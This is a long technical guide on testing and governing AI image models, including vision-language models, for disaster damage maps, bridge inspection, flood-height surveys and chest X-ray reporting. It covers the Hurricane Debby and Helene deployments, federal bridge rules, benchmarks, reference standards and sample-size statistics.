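A damage map could pass through all three tiers in a week. It might start in tier 1 as background for an internal briefing, move to at least tier 2 when coordinators use it to order searches, and reach tier 3 when it affects aid. Organisations should choose the higher tier when in doubt. An assessment typically takes one or two days in tier 1 and one or two weeks in tier 2, which is too slow for a search that starts the same day. An agency that expects to use such a map should do the assessment before the disaster, and the framework's developers recommend it for this kind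 of planning.

The framework does not prescribe test methods or performance levels. Organisations should set their own thresholds "where feasible", and must record a performance baseline before anyone signs off the system. In tiers 2 and 3, affected communities must take part in the testing. Their input could be valuable for a damage map, since residents may know that a house with a sound roof has been unsafe since the last flood. If testing reveals a problem that the organisation cannot fix, the final review before deployment can stop the project.

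The pre-deployment checklist in McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues' *SAFE AI Tools and Guidance* (2026) consists of questions, such as how the organisation will assess accuracy and whether it can reproduce good outputs in different circumstances. The questions are sensible, but almost any answer would complete the checklist. McElhinney and colleagues give more concrete advice on test data. They advise organisations to treat a vendor's data only as a starting point, and warn that test data from the same source as the training data can hide poor performance elsewhere.

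An organisation can fail some of SAFE AI's procedural requirements, for example by having no named person with the authority to pause the system or no plan for handling incidents. No outside body checks this yet. CDAC Network's *SAFE AI* page lists version 1.2, from August 2026, as the current version and still describes independent assurance as the next step. For now, a donor who wants that assurance has to write an audit into the grant or contract.

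### Hurricanes Debby and Helene

The best record of damage-assessment AI in real disasters comes from two hurricanes that hit Florida in 2024. Researchers at Texas A&M University ran a model on images that a Florida State University team had collected with small drones for state and local agencies. This was the first known operational use of AI to classify building damage in drone images during federally declared US disasters. Others had already used models on satellite images, for example after the 2023 earthquake in Turkey.

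The model was an image classifier, not a VLM. The system worked in these steps:

1. A drone photographed the area, and mapping software stitched the photographs into one large image in which every pixel has a latitude and longitude.
2. The researchers laid existing building outlines over the image.
3. The model, a type of neural network called an Attention UNet, assigned a damage class to each pixel.
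4. Software added up the pixel results inside each outline to give the building one label, such as "minor damage" or "destroyed".

The researchers built the model because drone teams collect more images than people can review. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* reports that teams at recent disasters delivered between 47 and 369 gigabytes of images a day. For training and testing, 130 annotators labelled 21,716 buildings in images from ten earlier disasters. The researchers trained eight models on 17,624 of these labels and tested them on the other 4,092, which came from two hurricanes, a tornado outbreak and a wildfire that were not in the training data. This test is harder than holding back some buildings from each disaster, and more relevant, because the next disaster will also be new to the model.

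The researchers scored the models by macro F1. For each damage class, precision $P$ is the share of buildings given that label that really belong to the class, and recall $R$ is another name for sensitivity. The score averages a combination of the two over all $K$ classes, here five:

$$\text{macro } F_1 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{2P_kR_k}{P_k+R_k}$$

A perfect model scores 1. The Attention UNet scored 0.511, the best of the eight, and random guessing scored 0.175. The result shows that the model learned something useful but made many mistakes on at least some classes. Rare classes count as much as common ones in this score, so a model can label most buildings correctly and still score poorly, and 0.511 does not mean that 51% of the labels were right.

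During the two Florida deployments, the model assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes, or 2.6 seconds each. There were 222 buildings from Debby and 193 from Helene, all in rural residential areas. Pennsylvania's emergency agency also asked the researchers to run the model on images of flooding from Debby's remnants, which a crewed aircraft had taken. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Research Directions*, give the details of the images:

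| Place and date in 2024 | Aircraft | Width of one pixel on the ground | Data received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branford, Florida, 6 August | Drone | 4.51 cm | 14.10 GB |
| Tioga County, Pennsylvania, 16 August | Crewed | 9–11 cm | 456 GB |
| Mayo, Florida, 27 September | Drone | 1.65 cm | 7.01 GB |
| Dekle Beach, Florida, 28 September | Drone | 25.3 cm | 0.015 GB |

The Dekle Beach image was coarse because the field team had shrunk it to send over a weak connection. The researchers judged the model's labels for it invalid and did not pass them on. When they later ran the model on the full-resolution image, 82.6% of the labels were different. The reported total of 415 buildings seems to include these withheld results, since the data volume given for Helene matches Mayo and Dekle Beach combined. Emergency managers therefore probably received fewer than 415 labels.

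The building outlines also often sat beside the houses in the image instead of on top of them, so the model was partly assessing gardens and roads. For Dekle Beach, the researchers corrected the outlines of 46 buildings by hand, and 39.1% of the labels changed as a result. This doesn't establish the performance loss of at least 39.1% that the main paper on the deployment describes, because a change could have corrected a mistake or replaced one wrong answer with another, and the researchers had no ground inspections to tell them which.

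Moving the data was the slowest part. About a day passed between the researchers hearing that images existed and being able to run the model on them. In one case during Helene, somebody carried the image to the emergency managers by hand, and the model could not run until the field teams had gone home. The first map files also needed specialist software, and the one mapping specialist available at an operations centre during Debby soon had too much to do, so the researchers added spreadsheets and PDFs with street addresses.

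Members of the research team checked every output before sending it. This caught the problem at Dekle Beach, but they worked remotely from the same kind of overhead image as the model, so they could not see a cracked foundation or water damage under an intact roof. They did not measure how well the labels agreed with ground inspections in these deployments, or whether the maps changed any decision or brought help to anyone sooner. Manzini and colleagues state that their account is not a study of accuracy. It is strong evidence that the system can run during a disaster, but it offers only weak evidence about how many labels were right.

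### CLARKE in 2026 and the use of VLMs

The system is now called CLARKE (Computer Vision and Learning for Analysis of Roads and Key Edifices) and also assesses road damage. By November 2026, 125 responders from 63 agencies in 14 states and Puerto Rico had trained on it, according to Texas A&M University's *Texas A&M disaster-response AI gains national recognition, expanded use among emergency responders* (2026). In 2025 the total was 91 people from 57 agencies. Training shows interest but does not mean that an agency has used the system in a disaster. Of 21 trainees who answered a survey in 2025, nine expected to use it in that year's hurricane season, 11 said maybe and one said no.

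Thomas Manzini, one of the developers, says that CLARKE provides assessments in minutes instead of 18 to 24 hours. The processing time in 2024 supports the figure of minutes, but the one-day wait for images would cancel most of the gain. The developers recommend putting computers in the field next to the drone team. An agency considering CLARKE should time the whole process, from landing the drone to opening the map.

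There appears to be no comparable record of VLMs assessing damage in a real disaster response. One prototype is PromptAid Vision, a website where experts upload crisis maps and drone images and receive descriptions, analyses and recommended actions from commercial VLMs. The experts can correct the text and score it for accuracy, context and usability (Wu, 2026). As of March 2026, the website had not yet been publicly deployed. Expert scores are a reasonable way to compare models, but an expert who sees only the photograph can miss the same hidden damage as the model. The recommended actions need separate testing, because a correct description can lead to bad advice.

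Manzini considers generative AI most promising before and between disasters, for tasks such as writing training material, according to Data-Smart City Solutions' *How AI Helps Cities Manage Disaster Response Data*. He also hopes it will eventually combine many sources of information for commanders. CLARKE's scores don't measure how accurate a VLM would be, but a VLM would face the same practical problems. If a building's outline is in the wrong place, the VLM may fluently and accurately describe the neighbouring house instead.

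### Speed and accuracy

The argument for using imperfect maps is that people trapped under rubble cannot wait for more accurate ones. Data-Smart City Solutions reports that, in tabletop exercises, emergency practitioners in Florida were open to 50% accuracy if they got the information within a day. Their tolerance for errors surprised Manzini. At the 2025 training, participants asked only one question about how the developers had evaluated the model. Most wanted to know whether the output would fit into their existing work.

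A simple calculation supports them up to a point. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 buildings have collapsed and teams can check ten buildings an hour. If they search in random order, they take 50 hours on average to reach each collapsed building. A map with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90% would flag 130 buildings, of which 35 have collapsed, and the teams would check the flagged buildings first.

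| | Collapsed buildings | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| No map | 50 | 50 hours |
| Flagged on the map | 35 | 6.5 hours |
| Missed by the map | 15 | 56.5 hours |
| All, with the map | 50 | 21.5 hours |

The map cuts the average wait by more than half, even though nearly three in four of its alarms are false. People in the 15 buildings it misses wait somewhat longer than they would without it.

This result depends on the teams eventually searching every building. If a coordinator crosses off the unflagged houses, nobody reaches those 15. It also assumes that the alternative is a random search, but in practice teams have emergency calls and neighbours who know who was at home. A wrong map can draw scarce teams away from that better information, especially if it looks precise. "50% accuracy" is also too vague to serve as a requirement, because a coin toss would achieve it on average if the only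 labels were "collapsed" and "standing".

The practitioners' tolerance is a good reason to accept a rough map for the first picture of a disaster and for deciding the order of a search that will cover every building anyway. But their answers came from an exercise, and they are not the people harmed when a building is missed. The case for speed is weakest for aid, because a household wrongly labelled "no visible damage" does not benefit from a quick assessment.

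Checking every label by hand will not work in a large disaster. A few researchers could check 415 labels, but an earthquake can damage tens of thousands of buildings, and the developers say that relying on their own team for oversight is not sustainable. An agency could instead send inspectors to a random sample of flagged and unflagged buildings on the first day, and stop using the map for individual houses if the share of wrong labels exceeds a set limit. The agency should set that limit before the storm season starts.

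## Meeting the requirements for infrastructure planning and inspection

US law requires trained people to inspect highway bridges, so a bridge owner who uses a VLM must follow more rules than an emergency agency that uses a damage map. These rules set standards for inspectors and their work, but no minimum accuracy for software. Planning surveys are subject to even fewer rules.

The stakes depend on how the owner uses the output. In a planning survey, a city might use street images to estimate the lowest floor height of every house and identify which ones a flood would enter. An error in one house's estimate rarely changes the plan, but it can change if the estimates are all too high or all too low.

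In defect screening, the model marks inspection photographs that may show cracks, rust or broken concrete. An engineer can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes, but a crack the model misses may go unnoticed.

The third use is to support a decision to close, repair or load-limit a structure. A wrong answer could leave heavy trucks on a weak bridge or cut off a town for no reason. Engineers calculate a bridge's safe load from its plans, measurements and inspection findings, so a VLM's description of photographs can prompt a new calculation but cannot replace it.

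### Who must inspect a bridge

The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) enforces the National Bridge Inspection Standards, which are binding federal rules for highway bridges longer than 20 feet (about 6 metres) on public roads. According to FHWA's *Questions and Answers on the National Bridge Inspection Standards* (2023), each state is responsible for inspecting these bridges within its borders, except federal and tribal ones, even if a city or consultant does the work. The state would also remain responsible if it hired an AI supplier.

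A qualified team leader must be at the bridge and take an active part throughout each routine, in-depth or underwater inspection (eCFR's *Inspection procedures*). A licensed engineer with six months of bridge inspection experience can qualify, as can someone with five years of experience, according to the copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile. Team leaders must also complete a training course and score at least 70% on the final test, but there is no equivalent test for software.

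In its non-binding answers, FHWA allows proven advanced technologies to "supplement but not supplant" inspectors. It notes that a drone cannot tap a bridge member with a hammer to check whether the material is sound. If drone photographs show worrying changes, an inspector must investigate by touch. The same reasoning applies to a VLM, which receives only the photographs. For steel members whose fracture could bring down the bridge, the inspector must get within arm's length to look for small cracks. A VLM could still review the photographs afterwards as a second check.

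Serious findings start a series of deadlines:

- The owner must immediately close a bridge that can carry less than 3 tons or that meets the owner's other criteria for closure.
- On the National Highway System, the state must tell FHWA within 24 hours of discovering a problem that warrants a full or partial closure.
- The owner must put up load-limit signs within 30 days of a calculation that shows the need for them.
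- Engineers must recalculate the safe load within three months of identifying a change that warrants it.

If a VLM flags a crack on Friday and nobody opens the results until Monday, it is unclear when the state discovered the crack, and therefore when the 24-hour deadline started. An owner should decide in advance who reviews flagged defects and how quickly.

The standards also require someone other than the original inspector to review the work. That reviewer could check a sample of the photographs in which the VLM found nothing.

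These rules were still in force in July 2026. In April 2026, FHWA's interim document *National Bridge Inspection Program (NBIP) Metrics* (2026) updated the agency's guidance on checking states' compliance. The standards do not cover railway bridges, footbridges, retaining walls or supports for road signs. FHWA encourages owners to inspect these structures, but the standards do not require them to send a qualified team leader, as they may have to for a road bridge.

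### The engineer's responsibility

State licensing laws generally allow engineers to seal only work that they did themselves or directly supervised. Using software does not transfer responsibility for the work to the software's supplier. In its 2024 policy statement on AI, which is not law, the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) likewise said that AI cannot be held accountable or replace a professional engineer's judgement.

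In a 2024 ethics case from the National Society of Professional Engineers, an engineer used AI-assisted drafting software and gave the resulting plans only a cursory review. The client then found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The society's ethics board concluded that the engineer had failed to supervise the work properly, but it did not object to the software.

Some AI output is fairly easy for an engineer to review. For example, the engineering company Parsons trained a model to find the structural nodes of the Bridge of the Gods, a truss bridge over the Columbia River, using drone photographs and 3D scans (ASCE, 2026). An engineer can compare those nodes with the drawings. Defect screening is harder to review, because an engineer can look at 50 flagged photographs but not at the 5,000 that the model passed. Before relying on the screening, the engineer needs to know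 how often the model misses defects on similar bridges. Holding the engineer responsible is only reasonable if the owner provides that evidence and enough time to act on it.

### Guidance on AI in critical infrastructure

US agencies have published several documents on AI that apply to infrastructure owners. All four below are voluntary.

| Document | Date | Testing | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
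| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | January 2023 | Show that the system is valid and reliable, and record the limits of the evidence | Show that it can fail safely, and decide who can switch it off |
| Department of Homeland Security (DHS) safety and security guidelines | April 2024 | Keep testing for errors and vulnerabilities | Design systems to recover quickly from disruption |
| DHS framework on roles and responsibilities | November 2024 | Test periodically and after incidents | Have redundant systems and include AI in incident plans |
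| Principles for AI in operational technology, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries | December 2025 | Test away from live equipment first | Keep people in control and build in fail-safes |

NIST published its framework nine months before President Biden's executive order on AI, so the framework did not depend on the order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. *Enhance Bridge Image Attribution Through Automated Post Image Processing* (Attanayake, Battu et al., 2026) mistakenly describes the framework as a response to the order. The DHS guidelines of April 2024 did come from the order, which included a plan to make parts of them mandatory, but the revocation ended that plan. An owner who wants a supplier to follow either DHS document should attach the text to the contract, in case the department withdraws it.

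Operational technology is the hardware and software that control physical equipment, such as pumps and signals. CISA and its partners advise against leaving safety decisions in these systems to language models. Their guidance has little bearing on a VLM that only sorts bridge photographs, but it becomes relevant if the owner connects its output to barriers or warning signs.

None of the four sets a minimum accuracy for finding cracks or a maximum error for a survey. Binding AI rules do not fill this gap for most owners, because the federal presumption for public infrastructure applies only to federal agencies and the EU's critical-infrastructure duties do not start until December 2027.

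For bridge inspection, the obvious fallback is to have people examine the photographs, which works only if the owner still employs enough of them.

### How well VLMs read structures

In the US, inspectors rate the main parts of a bridge from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent). *BridgeEQA* (Varghese, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether VLMs could do this from photographs. The researchers collected 9,586 photographs from inspection reports on 200 bridges in Vermont, produced 2,200 questions, and used half of the questions to test Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4 Fast.

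The simplest method gave the model all the photographs of a bridge at once, 48 on average. The proposed method gave it a map of how the photographs relate to each other and let it choose which to examine. With Grok 4 Fast, the proposed method raised the share of ratings within one point of the inspector's by 9.3 percentage points, a relative improvement of 13.6%. These figures imply a rise from about 69% to 78%. Earlier research found that 98% of inspectors' ratings were within one point of the median.

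The gap may be wider than it looks. Ratings in the dataset cluster between 5 and 7, so a program that always answered 6 could also score well. Some questions also describe part of the damage, which a model would have to find for itself in a real inspection. If a bridge deck deserves a 2 and the model gives it a 3, the answer counts as correct within one point, but under the federal standards a 2 is a critical finding and a 3 is not.

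How a product supplies the photographs can matter as much as the choice of model. On bridges with fewer than 30 photographs, the open model Qwen3-VL 30B was within one point for 23% of ratings when it received all the images together. With the map, which included descriptions written by a Gemini model, it was within one point for 77%.

Varghese and colleagues also found that models sometimes cited photographs that did not exist. Software can catch this error by comparing each citation with the list of files, but a citation of a real photograph that shows the wrong beam is harder to catch this way.

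*CivilBench* (Yuan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 972 engineering questions. The most relevant group has 286 multiple-choice questions about photographs, such as how much damage is visible, where it is and what material it affects. Scores on these questions ranged from 36% to 60% and averaged 48%, while guessing among the four options would give 25%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, and it scored 88% on a broader group of questions about hazards, causes and repairs.

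An engineer could easily misread that difference. A model may recommend a sensible repair for cracked concrete in general and still misjudge how far a particular crack extends. Gemini's overall score of 71% does not show this weakness. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better, but an owner should still ask for separate results on each task.

*Can Large Multimodal Models Inspect Buildings?* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that models were good at naming defects in building facades but, again, much less precise about where they were. Its dataset combines 12 earlier collections into 1,488 images with 4,527 defects. These include 2,042 straight cracks but only 21 rust stains, so the dataset provides little evidence of how well models find rust. It also excludes blurred images, which an inspector's camera will certainly produce.

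Attanayake and colleagues evaluated GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro for a project to label the Michigan transport department's archive of inspection photographs. They found that both models described images well, but judged them unsuitable as the main tool for detecting bridge components because the models invented details, gave varying answers and could not mark components accurately.

The report recommended a specialised system instead, which labels each pixel with a component such as a girder or pier. It labelled 92.1% of pixels correctly. Its average overlap with the correct regions was 70%, although the report also gives a range of 82% to 93% for individual components. The average falls below that range, so the two figures probably cover different sets of components. One of the report's authors developed the system, which is another reason for a buyer to test it independently. The report still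 describes human checking as essential.

### How a half-metre survey error changes a flood plan

The usual way to estimate a floor height from the street is to find the bottom of the front door. *Automated Wildfire Damage Assessment from Multi view Ground level Imagery* (2025) describes two earlier systems that did this with Google Street View images. More recent work adds a VLM, as Xiao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Recov-Vision*, point out. One simple calculation of the floor's elevation is

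$$\hat F = z + h - D\tan\theta$$

where $z$ is the elevation of the street, $h$ the height of the camera above it, $D$ the distance to the door, and $\theta$ the angle by which the camera looks down at the bottom of the door. If the software assumes that the camera is 2.5 metres above the street but it is really at 2 metres, every floor comes out half a metre too high. The VLM may have found every door correctly.

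This differs from random error, which makes some floors too high and others too low. For house $i$, the estimate is

$$\hat F_i = F_i + b + \varepsilon_i$$

where $F_i$ is the true elevation, $b$ the systematic error and $\varepsilon_i$ the random error. Averaged over many houses, the random errors tend towards zero, but $b$ stays the same. A larger survey therefore does not help.

Random errors can cancel out in a total, as missed houses and false alarms can on a damage map, but a half-metre shift would not. Xiao and colleagues used a VLM to judge from street video whether people had reoccupied buildings in two North Carolina communities after Hurricane Helene. Their better method misjudged some individual buildings but still matched the true net gain of 14 occupied buildings between two visits.

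Take an invented town of 1,000 houses, where planners count a house as flood-prone if its lowest floor is below the expected flood level.

| True floor height | Houses | Survey 0.5 m too high | Survey 0.5 m too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 m below flood level | 120 | Flood-prone | Flood-prone |
| Up to 0.5 m below | 180 | Safe (wrong) | Flood-prone |
| Up to 0.5 m above | 240 | Safe | Flood-prone (wrong) |
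| More than 0.5 m above | 460 | Safe | Safe |
| Houses counted as flood-prone | 300 in reality | 120 | 540 |

If the survey's height estimates are too high, it misses 180 of the 300 flood-prone houses. If they are too low, 240 owners may pay for protection they do not need.

The error grows when planners convert depth into money. Suppose a flood causes an average of $70,000 of damage to each of the 120 lowest houses and $30,000 to each of the next 180, or $13.8 million in total. If the floor heights are estimated half a metre too high, the 120 houses appear to have only shallow flooding, averaging $30,000 of damage each, and the 180 appear dry. The estimate falls to $3.6 million, and a town that needs a flood wall may lose the funding to a town that needs one less.

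Published accuracy figures may not reveal such a shift. *Automated Wildfire Damage Assessment from Multi view Ground level Imagery* reports no statistical difference between estimated and measured floor elevations. This is encouraging, but a small sample can produce the same result even when the error is large.

Studies of flood depth, a related task, have the same difficulty. Liu, Mohammadi and Taylor (2025), in *Knowledge-Guided Vision-Language Inference for Image-Based Urban Flood Depth Estimation*, reduced a VLM's mean error from 15.6 to 8.8 centimetres on 654 photographs from New York. This measure does not show whether the estimates were too high or too low, and the reference depths came from residents' reports. In *LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery* (2026), the best model without further training reached an R² of 0.612, which the researchers considered too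 low for reliable use. When R² is calculated as a squared correlation, adding half a metre to every estimate does not change it.

Responsibility for these surveys is also less clear than for bridges. A licensed surveyor, engineer or architect must certify the measurements in a FEMA elevation certificate, which records the height of an individual building. There appears to be no similar national requirement for a city's planning survey, or national limit on its error. The city can set its own limit and have a surveyor measure 50 randomly chosen houses. If the random errors have a standard deviation of 30 centimetres, that sample would estimate the systematic error to within about 8 centimetres, which is precise enough to detect a half-metre shift before the map affects anyone's flood protection.

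## Building the test set and its reference answers

The rules for hospitals, rescue agencies and bridge owners mostly leave it to the organisation to choose the test images, decide which answers count as correct and set the pass mark. These choices can turn a failing score into a passing one, so the order of the work matters:

1. Turn the intended use into a list of conditions and subgroups.
2. Collect cases that the model cannot have seen in training.
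3. Fix the reference standard.
4. Choose the measures, including the rules for scoring free text.
5. Write down the pass marks before anyone runs the model.

### Listing the conditions

Even a specific-sounding use, such as "drafts reports on frontal chest X-rays of adults", covers bedside and fixed machines, patients with chest tubes, and pneumothoraces of every size. For a damage map, the conditions might include the hazard, the building material, the camera and the number of days since the event. Few organisations can collect enough cases to test every combination, so a hospital might require separate results for bedside X-rays and small pneumothoraces, and only check that the other conditions appear in realistic proportions.

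The test set also needs look-alikes. A skin fold can resemble the edge of a collapsed lung, and a construction site can resemble earthquake damage. *DisasterVQA* (Al-Mohannadi, Firoz and colleagues, 2026) includes 12 harmless images of this kind, such as fireworks. GPT-4.1-mini answered every yes/no question about them correctly, but 12 images are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as about 22%.

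The answer categories should match the decision they inform. In *LADI v2*, Scheele, Picchione and Liu first tested whether classifiers could separate four levels of building damage in aerial photographs, and the classifiers did poorly. FEMA staff advised that it mattered more whether a photograph showed any damaged building, so the researchers merged the levels. An agency that pays different amounts for "minor" and "major" damage could not merge those two levels.

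### Cases the model has not seen

A model can score well on an image because the image or its published answer was in the training data, which testers call contamination. Suppliers train foundation models on huge collections of web data and often cannot say whether a particular public dataset was included.

The safest test images are those taken after the supplier finished training the model. A hospital's private archive is nearly as good, unless the supplier has already received it. The organisation should keep the reference answers to itself. It should also hold back part of the set for a final test, because if it tries ten prompts on the same 500 images and keeps the best, that prompt's score will be partly luck.

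Two X-rays of one patient, or two photographs of one street, share many features, so a supplier should not train on one and test on the other. Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, raise this problem with xBD, one of the most widely used sets of satellite images for damage assessment. Its documentation does not make clear whether the same regions appear in both the training and test parts, and such overlap could inflate published scores. They recommend that each combination of region and disaster appear in only one part.

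LADI v2 shows how much a classifier's score can drop on photographs from new disasters. The researchers trained a classifier on photographs of disasters from 2015 to 2022 and scored it by F1, which combines precision and sensitivity. For flooding, it scored 0.79 on unseen photographs from the same disasters and 0.53 on photographs from 2023 disasters. Some of the drop came from harder images, since the score of GPT-4o, which the researchers had not trained on their data, also fell from 0.73 to 0.61. The 2023 set had fewer hurricanes and more photographs from a camera that shoots at regular intervals, whereas photographers with handheld cameras tend to aim at visible damage.

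### Reference answers in medicine

| Reference | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | Findings visible on the image, such as an effusion | The whole panel can miss the same faint finding |
| Follow-up | Findings that time reveals, such as a fracture that shows on a later X-ray | Patients leave, and a new illness can look like an earlier miss |
| Pathology | Whether tissue is cancerous | Doctors take tissue mainly from patients they already suspect |

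A panel is usually the practical choice for a chest X-ray tool. Two radiologists can read each image separately, without seeing the model's draft, and a third can settle disagreements. The hospital should record those disagreements, because those cases are weak evidence of whether the model is wrong. A CT scan from the same day is a stronger reference for a small pneumothorax, but patients who have had one are usually sicker than average.

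Using pathology as the only reference can badly distort a model's measured sensitivity if doctors biopsy flagged patients more often than others. Suppose that 100 patients have lung cancer and a model flags 80 of them. Doctors biopsy 90% of the flagged patients and 10% of the others, confirming 72 cancers in the first group and 2 in the second. The model's sensitivity appears to be 72 out of 74, or 97%, when it is really 80%. Following up the patients who had no biopsy would reveal many of the other 26 cancers, so good studies often combine pathology with follow-up.

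### The same buildings from a drone and a satellite

In disaster work, the reference answers usually come from people looking at the same kind of overhead image as the model. Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Now you see it, Now you don't*, tested whether the image source changes those answers by comparing labels for 15,814 buildings hit by Hurricanes Ian, Michael and Harvey. Each building had a label from drone images and at least one from satellite images, all using the same damage scale and building outline.

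Drone and satellite damage labels disagreed for 32% of buildings when the researchers used the satellite image closest in date to the drone image. When they instead picked whichever satellite label agreed best, 29% still differed. Satellite labels generally showed less damage. Buildings labeled "major damage" from drone images were about 2.4 times as likely to have a milder satellite label as the same one. But the number of buildings labeled destroyed was similar in both sets.

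Labels from two satellite images of the same building disagreed only 7% of the time, which suggests that careless labelling does not explain the gap. The rate would probably have been higher if reviewers had not looked at the satellite views of each building together.

Nobody compared either label with a ground inspection, so the label from the sharper drone image can't be assumed correct. After Hurricane Laura, people mislabelled damage in drone images that had replaced inspections, and owners lost houses that could have been repaired. Ground surveys also have problems. *A Bayesian Approach for Earthquake Impact Modelling* (2024) found a large difference between satellite and ground-based damage rates after Haiti's 2021 earthquake. Some damage may not have been visible in the satellite images, or the ground teams may have chosen worse-hit buildings.

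Checking the labels only once also leaves errors. In *Looks Can be Deceiving* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2026), 187 people, mostly high-school students, labelled buildings from nine disasters. One reviewer checked each image, then a committee went through the results and changed 7% of the labels on drone images, 14% on images from crewed aircraft and 21% on satellite images. Most of the changes were to labels the reviewer had left alone, so a single reviewer seems to be better at fixing errors than at noticing them.

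Errors in the reference affect the score in two opposite ways. If a model is right about 95% of buildings, the reference is right about 90%, and their errors are independent, they will agree on

$$0.95 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.86$$

or 86%, so a good model looks worse than it is. But if the model and the labellers both miss a collapsed floor under an intact roof, they agree, and the model gets credit for the mistake. More labellers looking at the same image will not fix this, but ground inspections can, if their categories match the ones on the map.

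### Measures and pass marks

Overall accuracy is a poor measure when the important cases are rare. *DisasterInsight* (Tehrani, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could identify what each building in a satellite image was used for. Qwen3-VL-30B was right 91% of the time, but its macro F1, which gives each category equal weight, was 30%. Most of the buildings with a known use are homes, so a model can score high accuracy by recognising homes and still fail to find the hospitals, which a rescue coordinator may need most.

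The team should choose measures based on the harm that errors could cause, and report sensitivity for each urgent finding, false alarms per 100 images, and separate results for the subgroups on the list. The team also has to decide how to count refusals. If a model answers "cannot be determined" for a tenth of the X-rays with a pneumothorax, excluding those images makes its sensitivity look higher than a radiologist would find it in practice.

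A team that chooses its measures after testing can nearly always find one that the product passes. If an inadequate product has a 5% chance of passing any one test by luck, it has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests. Recording the measures, subgroups and pass marks in a dated document before testing prevents this and takes little effort.

### Scoring free text

Suppose the reference report for an X-ray is "Small left pneumothorax. Enlarged heart." and the draft is "Small right pneumothorax. Heart size normal." The draft matches the reference in length, style and vocabulary, but both findings are wrong.

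Word-overlap scores such as ROUGE-L would give this draft considerable credit, and they can also rank models in the wrong order. *DisasterVLG* (Diba, Al-Mohannadi and colleagues, 2026) trained two models on disaster images and compared them with GPT-5. On open questions, the smaller model scored 42.7 on ROUGE-L against GPT-5's 26.5, but 59.6 on factual agreement with the reference against GPT-5's 63.4. It had apparently learned to copy the wording style of the reference answers without getting more facts right than GPT-5.

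GPT-5 had also written those reference answers, which complicates any comparison that includes GPT-5. People and another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then checked the test set. Tehrani and colleagues also used a language model to write their reference reports from summaries of the building labels, and they treat the resulting scores as approximate. Model-written references are acceptable for practising a test procedure, but a hospital should not accept scores based on them as proof that a drafting tool is safe.

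**Clinical-error counts** are a more relevant measure. Radiologists compare the draft with the reference and count missed findings, false findings, and errors of side, size or severity, usually marking those that could change treatment. The draft above has two errors, one of them urgent. The method is slow, and radiologists disagree about which errors are significant. A plain total also gives a missed pneumothorax the same weight as a missed old rib fracture, so urgent errors need their own count.

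**Expert grading** asks specialists to give each report an overall mark or choose between two reports. It is faster and can capture qualities that are hard to list, such as whether a report is usable. However, fluent writing can sway graders, and they should not know which reports came from the model. In *RAPID* (2026), three PhD-level geographers graded disaster reports by several VLMs. The reports received high marks for factual consistency and the lowest for the feasibility of their recommended actions, a difference that a single overall grade would have hidden.

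A language model used as a judge can mark thousands of answers overnight. In *RAPID*, the model's marks followed much the same trends as the geographers'. But a judge that is given only the answer and the reference cannot detect errors in the reference. Judges can also give higher marks to long answers or answers in their own style, and their marks may change when the supplier updates them.

*DisasterM3* (Wang, Xuan and colleagues) used GPT-4.1 to grade written reports from 14 models, including GPT-4.1 itself. InternVL3-78B got a higher average mark than GPT-4.1 for describing disasters, and GPT-4o got a higher one for advice on recovery. This is mildly reassuring, but the study was not designed to measure whether GPT-4.1 favours its own reports.

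The checks on the DisasterVLG test set are a better guide to how far to trust a model's corrections. Gemini proposed edits to GPT-5's answers, and people reviewed a sample of the edits. About 70% of the major edits were valid, but fewer than 20% of the moderate ones were. The researchers accepted only the major edits.

When experts check a sample of a judge's marks, the sample should include answers the judge passed. If the judge passes 30% of wrong answers and fails no correct ones, a true error rate of 10% will appear as 7%. For urgent findings, having people read every case is safer.

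### How many cases are enough

The number that limits most tests is the number of true cases, not the number of images. If a model finds a share $\hat p$ of $n$ true cases, the Wilson method gives the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity as

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

The table applies it to a model that finds 90% of the cases in the test. The last column shows how many images an organisation would have to collect, on average, if 2% of them show the finding.

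| True cases | Found | 95% interval | Images needed at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% | 2,500 |
| 100 | 90 | 83% to 94% | 5,000 |
| 400 | 360 | 87% to 93% | 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88% to 92% | 50,000 |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many cases. If a hospital needs 5,000 images to get 100 cases in total, it needs 20,000 to get 100 cases in each of four equally large age groups.

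A hospital can save effort by searching its archive for positive cases and adding a random sample of negative ones. It can then estimate sensitivity and specificity separately, but it has to recalculate the share of alarms that are true using the real prevalence. The search also finds only the pneumothoraces that somebody noticed and recorded, which tend to be easier to detect.

A model that misses nothing has not proved that it never will. If its true miss rate is $q$, the chance of no misses in $n$ independent cases is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper limit:

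$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Even if a model misses none of 300 positive cases, its true miss rate could still be about 1%. At 2% prevalence, finding 300 positive cases would take about 15,000 images.

All of these figures assume that the cases are independent, but houses on the same street are not, and running the same image five times adds no new cases. Manzini and colleagues used Wilson intervals for their label changes and warned that the intervals might be too narrow, partly because one person labelled many buildings. A common correction divides the number of cases by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of cases in each group and $\rho$ is how similar the results within a group are. For 1,000 houses on 20 streets, with $\rho = 0.05$, the divisor is 3.45, so the test gives about as much information as one on 290 independent houses.

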